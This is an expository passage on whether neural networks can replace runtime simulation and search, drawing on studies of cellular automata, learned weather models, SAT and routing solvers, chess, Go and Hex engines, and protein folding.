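| 4 | Under 75% | Under 25% | 10 |

The last column, also from Burtsev, is good evidence that depth matters, since each further step took two or three more layers. When Burtsev's four-layer network received the rule as part of its input, it was nearly perfect at one and two steps but still got only about 75% of cells right at three and four, so working out the rule was not the main obstacle.

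But adding layers was not enough. In *Beyond Memorization*, accuracy at three steps improved up to about 12 layers, while accuracy at four steps stayed poor even with 16. Burtsev's ten-layer networks succeeded at four steps after training on the intermediate rows. The comparison is rough because the networks also differed in other ways, but it suggests that the 16-layer network failed at least partly because of its training. Making the vectors longer hardly helped. A four-layer network that learned to write out each row got more than 90% of rows right at every distance up to four steps.

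The same study turned the task into a game for language models, in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason at length before answering, scored 72% when predicting the next round and 69% when predicting four rounds ahead. With 20 friends and a more complicated rule, no model reached 10%, even for the next round. The number of steps can't explain that failure, because predicting the next round takes only one step.

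Whether a network does better by simulating or by learning shortcuts may depend on how much computation it has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that predicted a distant state of Rule 54 directly with networks that generated every state in between. With little computation, the direct approach did better on a measure that combines prediction error with the complexity of what the network has learned. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step approach suddenly did better. Finzi and colleagues infer that the direct networks had learned how larger patterns, such as moving *gliders*, travel and collide, but they did not examine the networks' internals to check.

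Errors can build up in a step-by-step simulation, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) describes a transformer whose attention stayed spread over too many positions when it looked up the rule. Its small first-step errors compounded over the run. A network whose structure matched the local rule reached 99.7% accuracy.

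### Weather forecasting with larger steps

Weather forecasting is a good practical test of whether a network can replace many small steps with a few large ones. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the equations of fluid motion repeatedly, advancing a short time with each step. The main global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used steps of seven and a half minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, advances six hours at a time and needs only 40. It was more accurate than the ECMWF model on about 90% of the measures they tested, and produced a forecast in under a minute on one chip.

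Larger steps can also reduce how much error builds up. For Pangu-Weather in 2023, Kaifeng Bi and colleagues at Huawei trained separate networks to forecast the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. For a seven-day forecast they ran the 24-hour network seven times, because running the one-hour network 168 times would have accumulated more error.

In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model as part of its regular service. It reported improvements of up to 20% over its physical model on some measures, and better forecasts of the tracks of tropical cyclones such as hurricanes. The physical model is still needed, because learned models like this one train on decades of past weather that physical models helped reconstruct, and they usually start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physical model helped produce. Much of the saving in computation is amortization,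 since the training data already contain the results of an enormous amount of simulation.

These forecasts are also coarse. GraphCast describes the atmosphere on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart and doesn't need to simulate each gust between them. A hurricane's track depends mostly on winds over a large area, which such a grid captures well. But its strongest winds occur in a narrow ring around the eye, and early learned models tended to underestimate them.

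Forecasts of the exact weather lose their value after roughly two weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast. A perfect simulation with unlimited depth would suffer from the same errors, so the limit does not come from a lack of serial steps. Learned models may underestimate this growth. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that when they made tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions, its forecasts diverged much more slowly than those of physical models.

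Learned weather models can also fail on forecasts well short of two weeks if their training data leave out the kind of event they must predict. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all storms of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, then tested it on category 5 storms. It consistently forecast storms weaker than those that occurred. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still predict them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The network had the same number of layers in both cases, so the difference came from what the data covered.

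## Neural networks on NP-hard search problems

Simulating the weather takes many steps in a row, but the total amount of work is manageable. In many scheduling, routing and design problems, the main difficulty is instead the huge number of candidate answers. The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a formula true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of *clauses* that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR:

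(*a* OR *b* OR NOT *c*) AND (NOT *a* OR *c* OR *d*) AND (NOT *b* OR NOT *c* OR NOT *d*)

This formula is true if *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false, whatever *d* is. A constant-depth circuit can check a proposed setting by testing all the clauses at once. Finding a setting that makes a formula true can be much harder, since 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible settings.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have solutions that can be checked quickly. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that any problem in NP can be translated into SAT, so a fast method for SAT would solve them all. A problem at least as hard as every problem in NP is called *NP-hard*.

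The obstacle is the total amount of work, not depth, since 10³⁰ small circuits could check every setting of the variables at the same time. A chain of thought of practical length doesn't help much, because a model that tests one setting per token covers only one setting in 10²⁴ with a million tokens. Some algorithms can rule out many settings at once, but every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

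Nobody has proved that SAT has to take this long, and whether P equals NP remains an open question. Since transformers that write polynomially many tokens are limited to P, they can solve 3-SAT in general only if P = NP. (Even a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial time. That 3-SAT needs exponential time is a stronger conjecture.)

### When training can pay for the search

A network can't avoid the search by memorizing answers, even for formulas with five variables, which can be solved by trying all 32 settings. There are 10 ways to choose three of the variables for a clause and 8 ways to choose which of those to negate, which gives 80 possible clauses. A formula can include or omit each clause, so there are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, formulas. Many differ only in the names of the variables or in which value counts as true, but merging those reduces the number by a factor of at most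 3,840.

Amortization can still work if the instances that people care about resemble one another. For example, a delivery company plans routes through the same city every day, so a network could learn from thousands of solved examples which districts belong together and which roads good routes tend to use. Training similarly helps networks play strong chess without looking ahead and predict protein structures, even though simplified models of protein folding are NP-hard.

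The network's answers don't always have to be right if they are easy to check. If each guess satisfies a formula with probability 20%, and the guesses are independent, ten guesses include at least one correct answer 89% of the time. Checking helps less when no solution exists, because nobody knows a quick way to confirm this in general. It also helps less in optimization, where measuring a route, for example, doesn't show whether a shorter one exists.

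### NeuroSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network called NeuroSAT to predict whether a formula has a solution. For the formula (*a* OR *b*) AND (NOT *a* OR *b*), the network keeps six vectors of 128 numbers each. Four are for the *literals* *a*, NOT *a*, *b* and NOT *b*, and two are for the clauses. It then repeats a round with two stages:

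1. Each clause adds up messages computed from the vectors of its literals and updates its own vector.
2. Each literal adds up messages from the clauses that contain it, combines them with the vector of its own negation, and updates its vector.

After 26 rounds, the network converts each literal's vector into a vote for or against "satisfiable" and averages the votes to get its answer. Every round uses the same weights, so the network can run for any number of rounds on a formula of any size.

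To make the training data, the researchers added random clauses to a formula until it had no solution, then negated one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. The two versions differed in one literal out of about a thousand, so a rough count of clauses or variables could not distinguish them. The only feedback was one bit per formula indicating whether a solution existed. Training used millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

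On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT's answer was right 85% of the time. It also learned to find solutions, although its training included none. At first, nearly all the literals vote weakly for "unsatisfiable". If the network finds a solution, the literals suddenly switch to voting strongly for "satisfiable", and their vectors form two clusters, one for true and one for false. Selsam and colleagues recovered a valid solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas by trying both ways of labelling the clusters.

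More rounds helped on larger problems. With 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas in 26 rounds and 25% in about four times as many rounds. The weights were the same, so some of the failures at 26 rounds came from stopping too early. The extra rounds increased total work as well as depth, so this result does not separate the effects of the two. With 512 rounds, the same network solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable problems about small graphs, such as colouring ten points so that no two linked points share a colour. The researchers had first translated these problems into SAT.

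NeuroSAT never predicted with confidence that a formula had no solution, and kept searching instead. Selsam and colleagues trained another version on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. That version was 100% accurate, apparently because it had learned to recognize those contradictions. The researchers describe NeuroSAT as vastly less reliable than conventional solvers, which have handled practical problems with millions of variables.

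### Finding short routes

In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Researchers usually score a tour by its *optimality gap*:

gap = (length of the tour − length of the shortest tour) / length of the shortest tour

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet the conventional solver Concorde finds the shortest tour of 1,000 cities in about ten minutes on a laptop, according to *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (2026). To improve on Concorde, a learned solver has to find tours of similar quality faster or work on larger maps.

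Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 16 machine-learning solvers on eight types of problem in *FrontierCO*, allowing an hour for each instance. One solver, LEHD, uses a transformer to build a tour city by city. Its gap was 0.72% on a standard set of artificial maps, 10% on maps from public collections with about 1,000 to 18,500 cities, and 77% on a harder set with up to 10 million cities. Feng and colleagues count a missing answer as a gap of 100%, and LEHD ran out of time on the largest map, so the 77% partly measures speed. They attribute much of the decline to training data that did not match the size and structure of the test maps.

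The learned part of a solver can still be useful. A simple method called 2-opt shortens a tour by repeatedly replacing two of its links. On the easier maps, 2-opt had a gap of 20.09% by itself and 4.19% when combined with a diffusion model called DIFUSCO. The conventional solver LKH-3 had a gap of 0.03%.

Feng and colleagues also had language models write programs to solve the problems. One program beat a leading conventional solver on the harder delivery-routing instances, and another did so on the easier instances of the independent-set problem, described below. Other programs did badly, and the average gap over all eight types of problem was between 13% and 20%, depending on how the model developed its programs. Most programs combined existing search techniques. The language model uses what it learned in training to choose a method, and the program still searches when it receives an instance.

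### A dispute over greedy algorithms

An *independent set* is a group of points in a graph, no two of which are linked, such as party guests who are all strangers to one another. Finding the largest one is NP-hard. In 2022, Martin Schuetz and colleagues at Amazon reported that a graph neural network matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of points. The network passes messages between linked points, much as NeuroSAT does.

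Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared that network with a much simpler greedy algorithm, which adds the point with the fewest links to its set, deletes that point and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until nothing remains. On random graphs where every point has five links, the greedy algorithm's sets were 6% larger than the network's. With a million points, it was also more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop.

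Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied to this paper, arguing that sparse random graphs favour greedy methods and look little like real networks, which often have a few points with very many links. After two small changes, their network matched the greedy algorithm on graphs with three links per point. It may still have done slightly worse on graphs with five, which they attributed to settings they had not retuned. They also reported that their network's running time grew as *n*^0.8, compared with *n*^1.15 for the greedy algorithm.

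A method with a better growth rate can still be slower until the problem is very large. If a network is 100 times slower at a million points, it would catch up at these rates only at about 500 billion points. Matching the greedy algorithm is also a low standard. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi note that slower conventional methods come within about 1% of the estimated optimum on these graphs, and they recommend testing on graphs with more than 16 links per point, where they expect the problem to become much harder.

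Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, ran a broader comparison. They trained each learned solver on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs, so unfamiliar data can't explain the results. For random graphs with an average of 30 links per point, the average size of the sets was:

| Solver | 1,000 points | 3,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| KaMIS (conventional) | 163.8 | 493.1 |
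| LwD (learned) | 158.4 | 473.3 |
| Greedy | 151.0 | 451.9 |
| LTFT (learned) | 150.0 | 449.0 |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | 143.8 | 413.4 |

KaMIS ran on a single processor thread and could handle graphs with a million points. The learned solvers needed powerful graphics processors, and none could train on graphs with more than 3,000 points within the researchers' limits.

The differences seem to come partly from how each method searches. LTFT adds one point at a time and never removes any. On many of the denser random graphs, it chose a point with the fewest remaining links more than 85% of the time, so it had largely learned the greedy algorithm. KaMIS can drop a point it chose earlier to make room for others. DIFUSCO produces a whole set at once. When Wu and colleagues improved its sets with a conventional search, the average set size on graphs with 3,000 points rose from 413 to 443, which was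 still below the greedy result.

Nearly all the methods, including the greedy algorithm, did about equally well on graphs from real social and research networks. Wu and colleagues conclude that these graphs are easy. NP-hardness was no obstacle on them, but a learned solver also had little to improve on.

### Random formulas near the threshold

Random 3-SAT gives researchers a way to control how hard an instance is. A clause rules out one in eight settings of the variables, because it fails only when all three of its literals are false. A random formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses therefore has, on average,

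2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions. With 100 variables, the average is about 5 trillion for 300 clauses, 250,000 for 426 clauses and 0.016 for 550 clauses.

Large formulas change from nearly always satisfiable to nearly always unsatisfiable at about 4.267 clauses per variable. The middle case above is near this threshold, and its formulas still average 250,000 solutions because a few have an enormous number while many have none. Formulas well below the threshold are usually easy because a solver soon finds one of their many solutions. Formulas well above it are also easier than those near it, because contradictions appear after the solver has set only a few variables. Near the threshold, the solver has to make long sequences of guesses before it reaches a solution or a contradiction.

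Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested networks on formulas with up to 256 variables on both sides of the threshold. They also used 4-SAT, which has four literals per clause and a threshold of about 9.93. They gave the networks more rounds for larger formulas and retrained NeuroSAT by a method that worked better than the original. The table shows the share of satisfiable formulas that each method solved:

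| Method | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% |
| QuerySAT, a later network | 92.4% | 66.6% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.2% |

The last method picks a violated clause at random and considers flipping one of its variables. It always accepts a flip that reduces the number of violated clauses and sometimes accepts one that increases it. Its scores may be slightly too high, because a formula counted as satisfiable only if some method had solved it, and most of the solutions came from longer runs of this same search. But this bias doesn't explain the networks' failures, because the formulas they failed on do have solutions. The networks were also slower. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, the search took 1.8 seconds on average and NeuroSAT took 14.6.

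Language models also do worse near the threshold, even on formulas small enough to solve by brute force. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, presented 3-SAT as a puzzle about choosing dishes to suit everyone's tastes. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on easy formulas but got about 10% right in the hard region. No formula had more than ten variables, and with at most 1,024 settings to try, exponential work can't explain the failures. The models were also free to write out their reasoning.

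The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy one. Its written reasoning showed that this was because it made guesses, worked out their consequences and backtracked when it found a contradiction, while GPT-4o guessed greedily and never backtracked. R1 still made mistakes, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses or giving up before it had tried every branch.

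Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, and even the strongest, GPT-5, had difficulty with larger formulas. They paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by a small edit, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. Scoring by pairs matters because most of the models tended to answer "satisfiable" regardless of the formula, and a model that always does so gets half the formulas right but none of the pairs. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, while random guessing would get 25%. The 35% figure is uncertain because only about 20% of GPT-5's runs with 50 variables finished in time. A conventional solver handled all of these formulas easily.

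### The overlap gap property

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't explain why some random problems have no known fast algorithm. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) gives the example of a club in which any two members know each other with probability one half. With a million members, the largest group who all know one another has about 40 people. A very simple algorithm finds a group of about 20, and no fast method was known to do substantially better, although Richard Karp had posed the challenge in 1976.

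The arrangement of the best solutions may explain this. A problem has the *overlap gap property* if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. In random graphs with many links per point, for instance, two independent sets that are both larger than about 85% of the maximum share either many of their points or few.

This gap defeats any algorithm whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. Suppose we turn one random graph into an unrelated one by replacing its links one at a time, and run the algorithm after each change. Its output also changes a little at a time, and by the end it has little in common with the first output. At some point in between, it must have shared a middling number of points with the first output. But if every output were near-optimal, the gap would rule that out. (The proof needs the gap to hold between solutions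 for different graphs in the sequence, and it does.)

*Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (Gamarnik, 2023) applied this result to the dispute over greedy algorithms. In a graph network with a fixed number of rounds, each decision depends only on nearby points, so changing one link affects few decisions. Earlier proofs about such algorithms imply that the network's independent sets are at most about half the maximum size when the graph is very large and has many links per point. Longer vectors or better update rules do not raise this limit. Gamarnik sided with the critics because a simple greedy algorithm already finds sets of about half the maximum size.

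Skenderi and colleagues point out, about their own tests, that the argument does not apply if the number of rounds grows with the graph. It may also be of little use when the number of rounds is fixed, because in a random graph with a million points and 20 links per point, information from any point reaches most of the others in about five rounds.

In *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020), Gamarnik, Aukosh Jagannath and Alexander Wein used a related proof to show that low-depth Boolean circuits fail to find near-optimal solutions to some random problems, including large independent sets in sparse graphs. Unlike most of the circuit results described earlier, this one concerns random instances and needs no unproved conjecture. However, the circuits have no majority gates, so the result covers transformers with constant precision but may not cover those with log precision.

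An overlap gap doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) shows that the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a random graph has this property, though ordinary algorithms solve it quickly.

These limits are hard to test on graphs of practical size. For a graph with *n* points and an average of *d* links per point, theorists conjecture that fast algorithms can't find independent sets much larger than *n* ln *d* / *d*, which is about half the maximum when *n* and *d* are huge. Wu and colleagues found that KaMIS regularly exceeded this figure by more than 20%, but so did the greedy algorithm in their tests. With 1,000 points and 30 links per point, the formula gives 113, while the greedy sets averaged 151. The formula is inaccurate for graphs this small, and one of the theorems behind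 the conjecture assumes more than e²⁰ (about 485 million) links per point.

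## Chess, Go and Hex with and without search

Board games let researchers measure directly how far training can replace runtime search. They can take one trained network, have it play with search and without, and compare the results. The usual unit is the *Elo* rating, which converts a rating lead of *D* points into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

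A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Ratings from different pools of opponents are not comparable.

Most of the programs below have two kinds of network output. A *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability of being the best choice. A *value network* estimates who will win from a position. *Tree search* uses both to examine positions that could arise later. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after that move. *U* is a bonus that is larger for moves the policy network rates as more probable and shrinks with each visit. When the simulation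 reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, the program is most likely to play the move it visited most.

Each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, so tree search adds serial steps as well as total work. Comparing play with and without search therefore can't separate their effects.

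### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a transformer to play chess well without search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. The 15.3 billion estimates took about 24 years of processor time. A transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers then learned to predict them.

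This network makes one forward pass for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted value, though people often describe it as choosing its move in a single pass. The passes can run at the same time, so evaluating every move separately multiplies the total computation but adds almost no depth.

In blitz games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, in the grandmaster range for that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because humans resign lost positions that programs would play on, the two pools of players rarely mix, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network sometimes played aimlessly in completely won positions, because the training labels gave every forced mate the same value of 100%, whether it took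 three moves or five. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave each at least a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed.

The fairest comparison is with Stockfish, the engine that labelled the training data. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711 and the network 2299. By the formula above, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. On 10,000 chess puzzles that required every move of the solution to be right, the network solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain the network's score.

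In a test of smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. The 32-layer network had narrower layers, so the drop doesn't show that depth beyond 16 doesn't help.

### The strongest searchless networks

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the strongest searchless chess network as of 2026, which they describe in *Chessformer*. It has 191 million parameters and was trained for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. It treats the 64 squares as tokens and adjusts its attention to the way pieces move. When it chose each move in a single pass, it was rated 2374 on a scale that puts Ruoss and colleagues' network at 2299, and it used about one fifty-sixth as much computation as that network. With one pass per legal move, it was rated 2466.

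Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained this network further by having it play against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, though some of that may be luck, since they picked it from many. They avoid calling these networks "grandmaster" because the ratings come from fast online games and tournaments between programs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only other recorded games against humans, five wins against one player rated about 2100.

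The rating scale is uncertain. *CHSM8* (2026) rated Ruoss and colleagues' networks against Stockfish and got 2505 for the largest and 2584 for a network half its size, which reverses their order.

All of these networks learned from search, so their searchless play is a case of amortization. Monroe and colleagues trained on games from an earlier Leela network that searched about 600 positions per move. In their early experiments, the strength of this searching teacher seemed to matter far more than the type of network it used.

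### How search and the network improve each other

AlphaGo Zero had no stronger engine to learn from, so it used its own search as the teacher. It began with random weights and played Go against itself, running a tree search before each move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *v* is the network's prediction of the result and *z* is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, *p* is the policy network's probability and *π* is the probability the search gave it, based on its share of the visits.

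Suppose the policy network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, but the search uses 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then moves the 10% toward 50%. In similar positions, the search now tries that move sooner and has more simulations left for the replies. It can then look further ahead, and what it finds becomes the next training target. Over 40 days and 29 million games, the network learned to produce in one pass results that had previously required a search.

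The final network still played far better with search. It rated 3,055 by itself, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, a program with search that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, it rated 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, although nobody can test the formula over so large a gap.

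The same comparison can be made for several chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero, the chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, and an older Leela network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a network trained with little compute, and *CHSM8* reports results for the model ChessLFM.

| Network | Amount of search per move | Policy network alone | With search | Gain |
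|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| Small-budget network | 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| ChessLFM | About 30 times as long | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |

The returns to search diminish. For the small-budget network, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 points.

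Leela's rating rose from 2,292 to 2,418 when it used its value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, which is mostly parallel work. The 400 simulations added another 440 points. Looking further ahead probably accounts for much of that second gain, but the search also evaluated perhaps 13 times as many positions.

### The exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved copies of the 9×9 networks at different stages of training and had them play while searching 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed per move to reach a given playing strength by a factor of about 15.

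Suppose a program searches 450 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a network of the same size would need only 450 / 15 = 30 positions to play equally well. With 100 times as much, it would need two. A further tenfold increase would bring the number down to 0.13, but a program has to evaluate at least one position. More training might still make it stronger, but can't reduce the computation per move any further. The ratio applies to computation, so if the extra training goes into a larger network, where each evaluation takes more computation, the number of positions has to fall even faster.

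Jones had expected that replacing search with training would take much more compute, because a search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to prepare the network for all of them. The replacement still saves compute overall only if the program plays enough moves for the reduction in search to exceed the added training.

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment and found that the rate at which training replaces search changes as play improves. For weak players, ten times as much training cut the search needed by a factor of about 40. For strong ones, it took 40 times as much training to cut search by a factor of about 13. Beyond a level 500 points below perfect play, at which a player would score only about 5% against a perfect one, larger networks were not enough and further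 improvement required more search. At perfect play, training and search could no longer be traded for each other, and a single combination of the two used the least compute.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a rough comparison for language models. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000, or 14 times as many. The similarity to Jones's factor of 15 is probably a coincidence, since tokens from models of different sizes take different amounts of computation.

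### Long forced lines

A forced mate is a good test of what a single pass misses, because the winning side has to find the right move every time. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often Monroe and colleagues' network, before any further training, played the whole line correctly in one pass per move:

| Moves to mate | Whole line correct | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
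| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Accuracy declines as the mate gets longer, partly because longer lines offer more chances to go wrong and partly because the first move gets harder. After the right first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains, so dividing 58.0% by 77.2% gives a rough accuracy for the first move alone.

The network's 15 layers may be too few for long lines, although researchers have found signs that such networks look some moves ahead internally. Training also explains some of the failures. Self-play training without search raised accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81% with no added layers. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was its second choice. Solving more puzzles does not always make a network a stronger player. A version trained only on puzzles improved from 93.9% to 96.8%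 on a large puzzle set but lost about 260 rating points.

Go has its own long forced lines, called ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones, sometimes across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero, even with search, learned them only much later in training.

### Rare positions and exact endgames

Networks also lose strength in positions unlike their training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a rather weak searchless network and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the back row at the start. Over 99% of its moves in Chess960 were legal, so it still followed the rules. Stockfish depends less on familiar positions because it searches from the current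 position. Against players on Lichess, the network had about the same rating in both games, perhaps because human players also rely on familiar patterns.

Search doesn't fix every weakness of this kind. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that without search, KataGo, a leading Go program, plays like a top-100 European professional. The paper also describes opponents trained to find KataGo's blind spots. One tricked it into passing when it should have played on, but even a small amount of search stopped this. Another strategy kept working when KataGo used heavy search.

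Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess endgame position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tables. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with these tables in endgames of three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With a queen against a rook, the policy network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions. A search of 400 simulations reduced this to 46.

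The policy network tended to make more mistakes in positions whose distance from mate was rare, which suggests that it had too few examples of them. Search can also choose the wrong move when the network misjudges the positions that the search reaches. In one pawn endgame, the policy network preferred the winning move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a move that only drew. With 2,700 or more simulations, the program played the winning move.

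### Chess on larger boards

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess generalized to an *n* × *n* board is *EXPTIME-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Such problems are provably outside P, so no transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can play perfectly on boards of every size. Unlike most of the results in earlier sections, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

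The theorem has little bearing on the ordinary board, where *n* is always 8. The number of legal positions is finite, roughly 10⁴⁴ to 10⁴⁵, so in principle a table could hold the best move for each, although nobody could build it. The theorem also covers positions that would never come up in a game.

In Jones's experiments, each extra row and column in Hex raised the training computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold, even when the program searched 64 positions per move. If that rate continued beyond the sizes tested, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much computation as a 9×9 one.

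## Protein structure prediction without simulating folding

Chess and Go networks learned from the results of earlier searches, while networks that predict protein structures learned from experimental results and, indirectly, from a much longer search by evolution. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Reading a chain's sequence is quick, but finding its shape by experiment can take months or years.

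For decades, the two obvious ways to compute a protein's shape looked hopeless for most proteins. The first was to simulate the folding. Molecular simulations advance about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps, each of which depends on the one before. The second was to search the possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy, which is usually the shape a protein settles into.

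### Levinthal's paradox and folding on a grid

In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how many shapes there are. A common version of the argument takes a chain of 100 residues, which has 99 links with two adjustable angles each. If every angle has just three stable settings, the number of shapes is

3¹⁹⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁹⁴

A computer that tested ten trillion shapes a second would need about 10⁷⁴ years to test every possible shape of the chain, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. This contrast is *Levinthal's paradox*. Levinthal, who estimated 10³⁰⁰ shapes for a longer chain and finer settings, concluded from it that proteins do not try shapes at random.

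A huge number of candidates doesn't make a search hard if there is a shortcut, but two proofs from 1998 make a general shortcut unlikely. They concern the *HP model*, in which a chain lies on a grid and each unit is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The energy falls by 1 for every pair of H units that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog post *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the example of the chain HPPH, which has five distinct shapes on a square grid. Only the U shape brings the two H units together. A chain of 100 units has more than 10⁴¹ shapes.

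In *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that finding the best shape on a flat grid is NP-hard. They did this by converting a known NP-hard problem, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once, into a problem about folding a chain. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a three-dimensional grid. As with satisfiability, the obstacle is total work, not depth, because a shallow circuit can count the contacts in any proposed shape.

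### Why natural proteins are easier

The proofs rely on chains that encode hard puzzles, which cells don't need. If P ≠ NP, real chains presumably can't all fold quickly into their lowest-energy shapes either, and some would get stuck in other shapes. A cell needs proteins that reach the same working shape every time. Evolution removed most sequences that got stuck or clumped together, because they would have harmed the organisms that carried them.

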